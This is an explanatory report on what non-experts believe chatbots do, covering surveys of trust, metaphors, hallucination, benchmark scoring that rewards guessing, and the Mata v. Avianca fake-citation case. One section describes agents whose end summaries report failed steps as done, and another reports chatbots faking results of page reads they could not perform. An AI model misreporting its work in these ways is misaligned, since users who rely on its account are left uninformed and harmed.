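Starting a new chat with all the details in one message is likely to work better than arguing with the model in the old one. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 59 when a simulated user gave it the details one by one, 77 when the user also repeated them all at the end, and 91 when it received them as a list in a single opening message.

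### Agents that report work they did not do

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files, to carry out a task in several steps. It usually ends by writing a summary of what it did. The model generates this summary like any other text, so it can describe a step as done when it failed or never happened. Suppose an agent tries to renew the woman's warfarin prescription and the pharmacy's website times out, but the agent's summary lists the renewal as complete. She relies on the summary and runs out of tablets. To check, she needs confirmation from the pharmacy, because asking the agent whether it is sure only produces more text from the same model.

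Research on programming shows how an agent's report of finished work can be wrong even when the agent has done some work. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs and then changed them over eight turns as new requirements arrived. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. An agent could truthfully report that a new feature is finished without mentioning that an old one no longer works. The percentages are of broken programs, so they do not show how often agents misreport their work.

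*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates an agent's consistency from its predictability, which includes whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. An agent that usually succeeds but does not recognise its failures is a particular problem for users, because its good record gives them less reason to check its work.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin examines the same systems through the slogans people use to describe them. Each slogan is a misconception that contains some truth but blurs at least one of four distinctions: between the training objective and the deployed system, between everything a model has learned and a single sample of its output, among three kinds of memory, and between competence at a task and agency.

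| Misconception | What is true in it | Distinction it blurs |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | The first stage of training is next-token prediction | Training objective and deployed system |
| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns which continuations are common | Learned distribution and single sample |
| It only repeats its training text | Models sometimes copy passages | Three kinds of memory |
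| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but products may store notes | Three kinds of memory |
| Post-training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Training objective and deployed system |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models are competent at many tasks without having human-like minds | Competence and agency |

This is a conceptual paper with no survey data, so it cannot show how common the misconceptions are or whether correcting them changes anyone's decisions. The influence diagram suggests which ones might matter. If the woman believes the chatbot remembers everything she has told it, she may assume it already knows about her warfarin and leave it out of her question. But whether she thinks post-training is a removable filter will hardly affect what she does about her knee.

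### What people in public health add

Most lists of the risks of language models come from computer scientists. For *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) consulted ten public-health professionals and ten members of the public who had looked for information on vaccines, opioid use disorder or violence by a partner. In separate online sessions for the professionals and the public, the researchers briefly explained how language models work, showed answers to sample questions, and asked participants to identify possible harms to individuals, relationships, communities and society. From the transcripts and notes, they derived 11 types of risk in four categories: risks to individuals, to human-centred care, to the information people share, and to accountability for the technology.

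The main addition to the diagram is harm from answers that contain no obvious factual error. One sample question was whether a "toxic" partner can be nice for a long time. The chatbot answered that such relationships can change if both partners are committed. Participants objected that the answer had missed that the person asking might be in danger. They also worried that people might put off seeking help from others, or reveal private information that someone could use against them.

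In the sessions, a professional noticed that an answer about long-term opioid use was unusually positive about the benefits, but none of the public participants raised concerns. The public participants were also more positive about chatbots in general, and mentioned the value of free information to people without health insurance. With 20 participants, the study shows what kinds of harm people can foresee, but not how often those harms occur. The briefing probably influenced which harms participants thought of, because it told them that the models do not necessarily produce accurate text.

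### Where experts disagree

Zhou and colleagues, in their public-health taxonomy, describe language models as predicting words without truly understanding language. Lin argues that the models have considerable functional understanding, meaning they can use information appropriately across many tasks, but lack the understanding that comes from human experience. The woman with the sore knee doesn't need to settle this, because on either view the chatbot can give a fluent answer that is wrong for her, and her best protection is to mention her medicines and read the leaflet. The debate affects her only if she draws a practical conclusion from it, such as that a chatbot that understands her will ask about anything important, or that one that understands nothing is never worth consulting.

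Experts also disagree about why long conversations go wrong. Laban and colleagues mainly blame the models' unreliability. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts more weight on models misreading what the user wants, and notes that the simulated users never corrected a model's mistaken assumptions. Developers need to know which explanation is right, but the advice to users to put everything in one message holds either way. The second explanation also gives users an extra reason to correct a wrong assumption as soon as they see it.

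The disagreement that matters most to users is about how far search makes up for old training text. Lin cites a test in which search results raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. But when Guan and colleagues connected models to search tools to answer questions about medical guidelines, the effect ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%. The tests covered different subjects and used different tools, so both results may be right. Users who assume that search has fixed the problem have little reason to open the linked page, but the evidence favours opening it for a drug dose or a recently changed rule.

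## What non-experts believe chatbots are and do

The next question is how much of the expert account non-experts already share. The evidence on chatbots comes from separate teams that studied different people between 2023 and 2026, using focus groups, drawings, chat logs and polls.

### How people think chatbots produce answers

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study folk theories, the informal explanations people form for things whose workings they cannot see. Participants had theories about where chatbots get their knowledge, how they process it, what they are like, and what users can expect from them. They based these theories on their own experience with chatbots, comparisons with familiar objects, and terms such as "machine learning". Such terms can easily mislead people, who might conclude from "learning" that correcting a chatbot today will improve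 its answers for everyone tomorrow, although the model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

The best figures on how common such theories are come from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by Tavern Research and the Searchlight Institute, a think tank. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The institute's own analysis focused on attitudes, but it released the data, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the answers to the questions about how chatbots work.

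| Question | Most accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots mainly do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What does it do when it answers? | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned: 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; it follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%; a human writes each answer: 6% |
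| What is a hallucination? | The AI makes something up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

Most people therefore know what a chatbot is for, but far fewer know how it produces an answer. Since 39% were right about training and only 28% about answering, at least 11% knew that AI learned from text but were wrong about what it does with a question. They may think it stores all the text it has read and looks up the right passage when someone asks.

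People who used chatbots regularly did no better than others on the third question, where 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, even though they were more likely to be right about training. Using a chatbot gives people little opportunity to discover how it answers, because a generated sentence looks the same on the screen as one copied from a source. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% to 49%), but the difference is within the margin of error, which was 3.2 percentage points for the full sample and would be nearly six for a group the size of the chatbot users.

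Mishra suspects that believing chatbots look up answers in a database leads people to trust those answers too much. This is plausible, but the belief is partly true of chatbots that search. These figures also do not show whether people who held the belief trusted answers more than others did.

The format of the questions also affects what the figures mean. On the third question, the four shares add up to 100%, so people who had no idea were apparently counted under one of the four answers. Unlike the radon questionnaire, the survey therefore didn't separate firm misconceptions from guesses. Some of the 45% may never have thought about the matter before and chosen "database" because it sounded reasonable. The hallucination question tests jargon, and a person could know that chatbots make things up without having heard the word for it.

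### The metaphors people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason, an open question that doesn't suggest an answer. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and collected 12 months of data between May 2023 and August 2024. They removed answers that people had probably written with ChatGPT, then sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 groups using software and their own judgement.

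The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Another 5% compared AI to a library or encyclopedia. Search engines and libraries, the two groups closest to the database belief, make up about 14% of the metaphors, far less than the 45% who chose the database in the Searchlight survey. The two results are compatible, because a person can think of AI as an assistant and still believe that it looks things up, and because Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general, more than a year before the Searchlight survey. But the difference is a good reason not to treat 45% as the share of people who ordinarily think of AI as a database.

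People's reasons for choosing a metaphor were often more informative than the metaphor itself. One person compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer". Another compared it to an uncle who is right half the time, because he has a lot to say but doesn't understand the context. Several who chose an assistant added that assistants make mistakes. So comparing AI to a human helper doesn't by itself show that someone expects reliable answers.

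To see how metaphors relate to trust, the researchers scored each one for human-likeness, warmth and competence. They measured human-likeness by using a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" in a sentence containing the metaphor with the probability of "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counted as human-like. For warmth and competence, they used software to measure how close each metaphor was in meaning to lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

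Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of AI use and the date of the answer explained 12% of the variation in how much people said they trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. People whose metaphors were warmer or suggested more competence tended to trust AI more, as did people who compared it to a brain or a god. Those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Over the period, the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34% and their warmth by 41%, while the competence they suggested fell by 8%.

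These links are real but modest, since nearly four fifths of the variation in trust remained unexplained. They also don't show that a metaphor causes trust. Finding AI useful may lead people both to trust it and to choose a flattering comparison, and because participants gave the metaphor first, writing it may have influenced their answers about trust. A campaign that replaced "genie" with "tool" might therefore change how people talk about AI without helping them to recognise a wrong answer. The automatic scores can also be odd for individual answers. "Shoddy thief" received a positive score for warmth, as did an answer that described a computer predicting the next word without understanding. That second answer is close to the experts' account of the first stage of training, but it scored low in competence.

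### Abilities people assume a chatbot has

People also reveal what they believe about a chatbot when they ask it for something it cannot do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot offered free access to OpenAI's models but could only receive and return text. It could not open web pages, run programs, read files or recall earlier conversations. A user who pasted in a web address and asked for the data on that page was assuming an ability it lacked.

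The researchers used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, and people then checked the 754 it flagged. They found at least one of eight possible misconceptions in 450 of these, which is 60% of the flagged conversations but only about 4% of all those screened. The 4% figure is the better guide to how often such requests occur, but it is approximate, because the screening may have missed some cases and some users may have been testing the chatbot rather than misunderstanding it.

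How the chatbot responded may matter more than the count. It clearly refused in only a minority of the 450 conversations. In others it answered with some qualification, or produced text as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, clear refusals were rarest where the result was easiest to fake. Experience can then strengthen a false belief. A user who asks for a summary of a web page and receives a plausible one has no reason to suspect that the chatbot never opened the page, and will probably ask the same way next time.

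Whether users are wrong to believe that a chatbot can run code depends on the product and the date. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to run Python programs in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. A user who expected a chatbot to run code could be wrong on one website and right on another that looked much the same.

### Where people think their data go

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 adults who had used chatbots and asked them to draw what happens to the information they type. They recruited participants through mailing lists, public libraries, Craigslist and Prolific. Each participant used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to book a hotel in New York, with a fake profile and prompts that the researchers supplied. ChatGPT searched through Expedia, a separate company, while Gemini used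 Google's own hotel service. Participants stopped just before submitting the booking, then drew a diagram of where the data had gone, explaining it as they drew.

The researchers identified four mental models, each giving the chatbot a different role. In the "Representation" model, for example, people saw the chatbot as standing for its parent company. Participants had simple, similar pictures of the ChatGPT booking but more complicated ones of the Gemini booking. They also trusted the ChatGPT booking more and had fewer concerns about it. This surprised the researchers because the ChatGPT booking involved an additional company, and people generally trust a company's own services more than those of outside companies.

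The researchers attribute the higher trust to the simpler picture. If they are right, some people feel safe because they haven't thought about everyone who handles their data. But the study had 21 participants and only one chatbot of each kind, so the difference could also reflect what people thought of Google. Trust that a company will handle personal data properly is also separate from trust that a chatbot's answers are correct, so someone may rely on every answer and still refuse to type in an address.

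### Beliefs about memory

Lin's list of misconceptions includes both the belief that a chatbot remembers everything about the user and the belief that it remembers nothing. There is little evidence on how common either is. One of the eight misconceptions in the programming study was that the chatbot would remember earlier sessions. This shows that some people assume too much memory, but not how many do so with today's products, many of which save notes from past chats. There is even less evidence on the opposite belief, and chat logs are a poor source of it, because a user who thinks the chatbot has forgotten everything will explain the problem again, but so would a careful user who knows how the memory works.

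Each belief can lead to a bad decision. A person who thinks the chatbot remembers everything may leave out a fact that changes the answer, as the woman taking warfarin might. Someone who thinks it remembers nothing may not realize that an old note is affecting the answer. Suppose a man once asked for recipes for his diabetic mother, and the product saved a note that he needs to avoid sugar. Months later he asks what to eat before a long bike ride and gets advice meant for someone with diabetes, which is wrong for him. If he believes that every chat starts from nothing, he won't think to check the saved notes.

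A correct belief that a chatbot remembers nothing can also cause trouble if people take it to mean that the company stores nothing. The WildChat chatbot had no access to earlier conversations, but its operators stored them all, with users' agreement, and researchers made the collection public. A person who asks a chatbot "What did I tell you yesterday?" learns something about what the model can use in its next answer but can't tell from the reply what the company has kept.

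### How much people say they trust chatbots

For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Oxford researchers Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. They asked how much people trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots and five other sources, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". Each person answered for two of six topics, so each figure below is based on about 650 people.

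| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust chatbots very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every topic, more people trusted experts and online search than trusted chatbots, and more trusted chatbots than trusted newspapers and television or social media. More people also trusted friends and family than trusted chatbots, except on climate change. The comparison with search is becoming harder to interpret because search engines now often put an AI-generated summary above the links, so someone who trusts Google more than chatbots may be reading a language model's answer there.

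Trust varied little among the first five topics, and only relationships differed much from the rest. People were about as likely to trust a chatbot on the law as on public services, although an error about the law may do them much more harm. This gives little sign that people distinguish between subjects where chatbots often make errors and subjects where they rarely do. It doesn't prove that people's trust is badly calibrated, because the survey did not measure how often chatbots are right on each topic.

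Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. The odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among people who used them at least weekly as among everyone else. For example, if half of the occasional users and non-users trusted chatbots on a topic, odds four times as high would mean that 80% of regular users did. Regular use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more.

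This link also means that the survey probably overstates the British public's trust. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot and about 68% used one weekly, compared with 58% and 35% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. If only 35% of the sample had been weekly users and nothing else had changed, the share trusting chatbots on health would have been about 57% rather than 67%. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the ranking of sources and topics is more dependable than the percentages.

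The public seems far more suspicious in American polls. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Yet 51% said they used AI for research. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reported that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe and half did not trust it to be helpful.

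The Pew Research Center's survey of February 2026 covered use of chatbots and confidence in using them more than trust in their answers. Gottfried and colleagues report that 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work, while 13% of all adults used them for news and one in ten for emotional support. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. Since about half of adults do not use them, that is more than a third of users. Being confident in using a chatbot is not the same as trusting its answers, because a person may feel sure of her ability on the grounds that she knows when to doubt it.

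### Why surveys of trust disagree

Much of the difference between Britain and the United States could come from which answers the researchers counted as trust. The British figures include people who trust chatbots "somewhat", while the American figure of 21% leaves out those who trust AI "some of the time". Including them raises the American figure to 70%, about the same as the British figures for most topics. The two phrases aren't equivalent, and the samples differ in other ways, but a reader who saw only the headlines would think the two publics disagreed sharply.

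The surveys also measure different things. When Pew asked Americans what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, about three in ten mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, while others thought of generated images and videos. Someone who thinks of generated videos when answering a question about "AI" isn't rating the chatbot she uses for spreadsheets. Other questions are about trust in institutions. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. People could hold both views and still think chatbots' answers are usually right.

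A survey question about trust in chatbots in general doesn't measure how much people trust the particular answers they get, because people don't ask chatbots questions at random. Suppose a man thinks a chatbot is right about recipes 95% of the time and about tax 50% of the time. If asked how often he trusts AI, he might say "some of the time". But if nine out of ten of his questions are about recipes, he will accept nearly everything it tells him. His survey answer and his behaviour would be consistent, although Quinnipiac's analyst called the gap between use and trust a striking contradiction.

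People can also judge a particular answer by how clear and detailed it is, or by whether it conflicts with what they already know. The traveller who asked about her fare generally trusted the airline's assistant but doubted what it told her. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is unreliable may still find no fault in a particular answer. A poll showing that most people distrust AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its errors.

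### What interviews catch, and who is missing

A fixed survey question cannot show what people meant by their answer. *Generative Confidants*, a 2026 study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, reports that some participants described the technology as objective and unbiased. It asks whether such people think the technology is truly impartial or only that it lacks one person's point of view. Both groups would tick the same box in a survey, but the first belief is a misconception that could lead someone to take a one-sided answer as neutral, while the second is much closer to the truth.

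Interviews can also show how people explain a failure. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Those with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and some became afraid of AI in general. Both groups would answer "yes" if a survey asked whether they had ever seen a chatbot make a mistake, but the novices would need an explanation of why the error occurred, and the others might not.

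In interviews, people may invent a theory on the spot because someone has asked for one. Chat logs avoid this problem, but researchers have to guess the belief behind a request. O'Brien and colleagues tried to record cases where users seemed to expect the chatbot to test a program. They gave up because they could not agree whether a user who asked if a program "works" had any particular idea of what the chatbot would do. They also found no clear evidence that users were surprised by different answers to the same question, because few users repeated a question. Such beliefs could be common even if they don't show up in chat logs.

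The people in these studies are not typical of current or potential chatbot users. Prolific supplied all the participants in the two larger studies, the metaphor study and the Oxford survey, and some of those who drew diagrams. Its members are comfortable online, and in the Oxford sample 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Oddly, older people trusted AI more than younger people did in the metaphor study, and the Oxford researchers found the same for elections, health and the law. Recruitment could explain this, since older people who join a website to answer surveys may well be more at ease with technology than others their age.

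These studies include few children or teenagers. One exception is *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, in which a student compared generative AI to a helpful friend because its answers were "friendly and accurate". The studies also cover little of the world beyond the United States and the United Kingdom. Those countries have about 320 million adults, and even if all of them used ChatGPT each week, they would make up little more than a quarter of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reports. The WildChat users were more international, with the largest groups in the United States, Russia and China, but they were anonymous, and the conversations in the study were all about programming. Language models often have less training text in languages other than English, so people who use them in those languages may encounter more errors, and these studies show almost nothing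 about what those people expect.

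## Taking a generated answer for one that was looked up

In the Searchlight survey, 45% of Americans thought a chatbot answers by looking things up in a database. People who believe this think of an answer as a record that someone stored in the system or that the system fetched from elsewhere. To them, an answer with a specific date, name or page number would seem to need a source, because otherwise there would have been nothing to fetch.

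This reasoning is sound for most reference tools, but not for a language model answering from its weights, which seldom leaves a blank, as with the opening year of the small town's bridge. A phone book gives no number for a plumber it doesn't list. Some of its numbers may be out of date or misprinted, but somebody supplied each one. People who think of a chatbot this way will expect some old records, some bad ones, and a blank where no record exists.

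### Why models answer without a record

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in January, June and July, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) begins its explanation with the first stage of training. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. The article compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to work out an animal's birthday from its picture.

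Kalai and colleagues make the argument exact by relating writing to a true-or-false test. Half the test statements are true ones from the training text, and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements it misjudges, as long as plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. If a person's birthday never appeared in that text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It then misjudges about half the test statements, so nearly every date it writes for that person will be wrong.

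The researchers estimate how many facts are missing by counting those that appear exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in a large body of text, many others probably don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has finished only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training text is true. In the later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

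This result applies to an idealised model before post-training. A finished chatbot could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", so the researchers reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that it persists largely because of how developers score their models.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Developers compare models by their scores on standard tests. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

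Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer also earns nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, so the model should always guess. Over 100 such questions, it would gain about 20 points and give about 80 wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model does better to say "I don't know".

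| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for the 20% guess | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

The last column follows from a formula in the 2025 paper. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points.

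The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is two percentage points ahead on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

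In an experiment for their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, so ordinary scoring discourages a useful fix. The experiment didn't measure how often developers have rejected one for that reason.

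### When the chatbot really did look it up

Asking where a particular answer came from, as with these three answers about the bridge, is more useful than telling people that "chatbots don't look things up." Many chatbots now search the web, so that message would be wrong for many of the answers people see.

| How the chatbot produced the year | What the user sees | What the source shows |
|---|---|---|
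| From its weights, without searching | "1931", with no link | There is no source to open |
| From a page it retrieved | "1932", with a link to the council's website | The page gives 1932 as the opening year |
| With a citation that does not support it | "1931", with a link to the same website | The page describes the bridge but gives no opening year |

The second and third answers look the same until someone opens the link.

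The best current figures on how well models answer from memory come from AA-Omniscience, a test covering a range of subjects. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in autumn 2026. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a main score of 46, which means it answered about 22% wrongly and declined about 10%.

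Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher, at 54, even though it gave fewer right answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the figure in its title from the same test. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate over the questions a model did not get right, rather than all questions. The score and the rate together imply that Carbon got about 56% right and 2% wrong and declined the other 42%. So about 3% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. Someone who has learned from one chatbot that a specific answer is nearly always right could be badly misled by another.

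Older models did worse on SimpleQA. In the 2026 paper's tests, the share of wrong answers was 28% for Gemini 3 Pro, 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. Both tests use difficult questions, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

References are a special case because an invented reference looks just like one that was looked up. *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (Mallett, 2025) has an alarming figure in its title, but such a figure can include real references that contain errors. In a study published the same month in *JMIR Mental Health*, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders. Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented and another 64 were real but contained errors. Together that is 56%, but a reader can usually still find a real paper from a faulty reference. The share of invented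 references was 6% for depression and nearly 30% for the other two disorders, which have a smaller literature, as the argument about rare facts would predict.

Retrieval removes some of these errors, but a model can still misreport a text it has been given, as Zeng and colleagues found with updated medical guidelines. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest audit of news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers.

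In the same audit, the journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as a missing source, a misleading attribution or a claim that the cited page did not support. Serious sourcing problems were more common than major inaccuracies, so some of the badly sourced answers must have been broadly correct. The audit is more than a year old, and it covers news, where facts change quickly. Broadcasters also have an interest in how chatbots credit their work, though that is less likely to have affected their judgement of plain factual errors.

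More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had repeated false claims circulating online, before and after its staff published articles about those claims. If a chatbot retrieves a page that contains a false claim, its answer can match the source exactly and still be wrong.

### Mata v. Avianca

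In 2023, a New York lawyer got into serious trouble because he believed that ChatGPT looks things up. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late, and his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would help. It supplied several, with names, courts and dates, and Schwartz put them in a brief that a colleague signed. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, six of which did not exist.

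Schwartz told the judge that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine and had believed that it "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He searched for one of the decisions, could not find it, and assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was. When the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

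Asking ChatGPT whether the citation was real could not settle the question, because the same model had generated the citation. The failed search could have shown that the citation was made up, but only to someone who thought ChatGPT could invent citations. Anyone who assumed that every citation came from a record would conclude only that the record was somewhere else.

How much a failed search should change a lawyer's mind depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose her databases contain 60% of real cases, so a search for a real case fails 40% of the time, while a search for an invented one always fails. If she first thinks there is a 30% chance that a citation is invented, a failed search should raise that to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 52%. If she starts at 1%, it rises only to about 2.5%. If she starts at zero, as Schwartz in effect did, no number of failed searches will change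 her mind.

Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Voss describes them all as US cases. One filing with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations led to a penalty of more than $110,000. The tracker cannot show what share of filings contain such errors, and part of the increase is probably due to judges and opposing lawyers looking for them more often.

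Most of these lawyers also probably did not share Schwartz's belief. After so much publicity, many must have known that chatbots invent cases but were in a hurry or assumed a colleague had checked. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat invented citations as a professional's failure to check, not as a tool's excusable error. According to Lin, courts responded to *Mata v. Avianca* with orders about disclosing and certifying AI use, some of which cover AI in general rather than the specific risk of invented sources. A lawyer could comply with a disclosure rule and still cite a case that nobody has read.

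Law is unusual because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation. When a chatbot invents a source for a school essay or a family's decision about a care home, perhaps no one will ever look it up.

### How users confuse generation with search

Other users shared Schwartz's picture of ChatGPT. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews in which some users described it as a "super searcher". They thought it ran a live keyword search of the internet, or of a database drawn from the internet, and combined the results. All those who explained more accurately how it generated text had technical backgrounds. "Super searcher" was a poor description of ChatGPT as most people first knew it, but it fits a chatbot that has just searched the web fairly well. People who formed this belief early may therefore see later products as proof that they were right.

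*Building Appropriate Mental Models* (Brachman et al., 2025) studied 24 users of a chatbot that could search for information, all of whom worked for a large international technology company. Seventeen talked about the chatbot's search abilities, while only nine mentioned ideas such as language models, according to the summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025). Lin cites the study as evidence that users confuse generation with search.

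This chatbot did search, so talking about search was not a mistake. But people who think only of search may overlook the second step, in which a model writes new text about what the search found. Many participants judged answers by simple features such as length instead of by how credible the sources were, and they were highly confident in some wrong answers. Even employees of a technology company did this, so the general public may well do no better, though 24 people are too few to show how common the confusion is.

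The study mainly recommends that chatbots show which sources they checked and which they used in the final answer, so that users can see what the answer is based on. But users may not look at information they are offered. Of the 16 participants who wanted more detail about how the system worked, only 11 opened the details it provided. Experiments on displaying sources only partly support the recommendation, and the effect depends on how easily users can check an answer against the sources.

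### Whether to open the source

People who think a chatbot looks up every answer have little reason to open the sources it links to, because they expect the page to repeat what they have just read. They have more reason to check if they know that a model wrote the answer and may have done so without using the page, or may have misread it.

Not every link is worth opening. Suppose checking takes one minute and always reveals any error. If one answer in ten of a certain kind is wrong, checking is worthwhile when acting on an error would be worse than losing ten minutes. If one in 50 is wrong, the error would have to be worse than losing 50 minutes. Checking the year a bridge was built for a pub quiz may not be worth a minute, but checking a court citation or a drug dose nearly always is. People who conclude that chatbots make everything up will waste time checking the capital of France, or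 will reject a correct answer that one click would have confirmed.

Clicking a link helps only if the reader looks for the particular claim. A page about the right bridge can still lack the year, and a real court decision can say something different from the chatbot's summary of it. When an answer has no link, the reader has to find a source independently. Many people already do something like this. In interviews for CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization*, chatbot users described moving back and forth between chatbots, news sites, search engines and official sources. If a thorough search finds nothing, the chatbot may have invented the answer, and the reader should not act on it until they find a source.

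## Taking confident wording and self-explanation as signs of accuracy

People who don't check an answer against a source have to judge it by its text. This works fairly well when the answer comes from another person. Someone who only half remembers when a bridge opened will usually hesitate, name a decade instead of a year, or add "I think". So a listener can take a fluent, detailed reply as some evidence of knowledge, although people are often surer than they should be.

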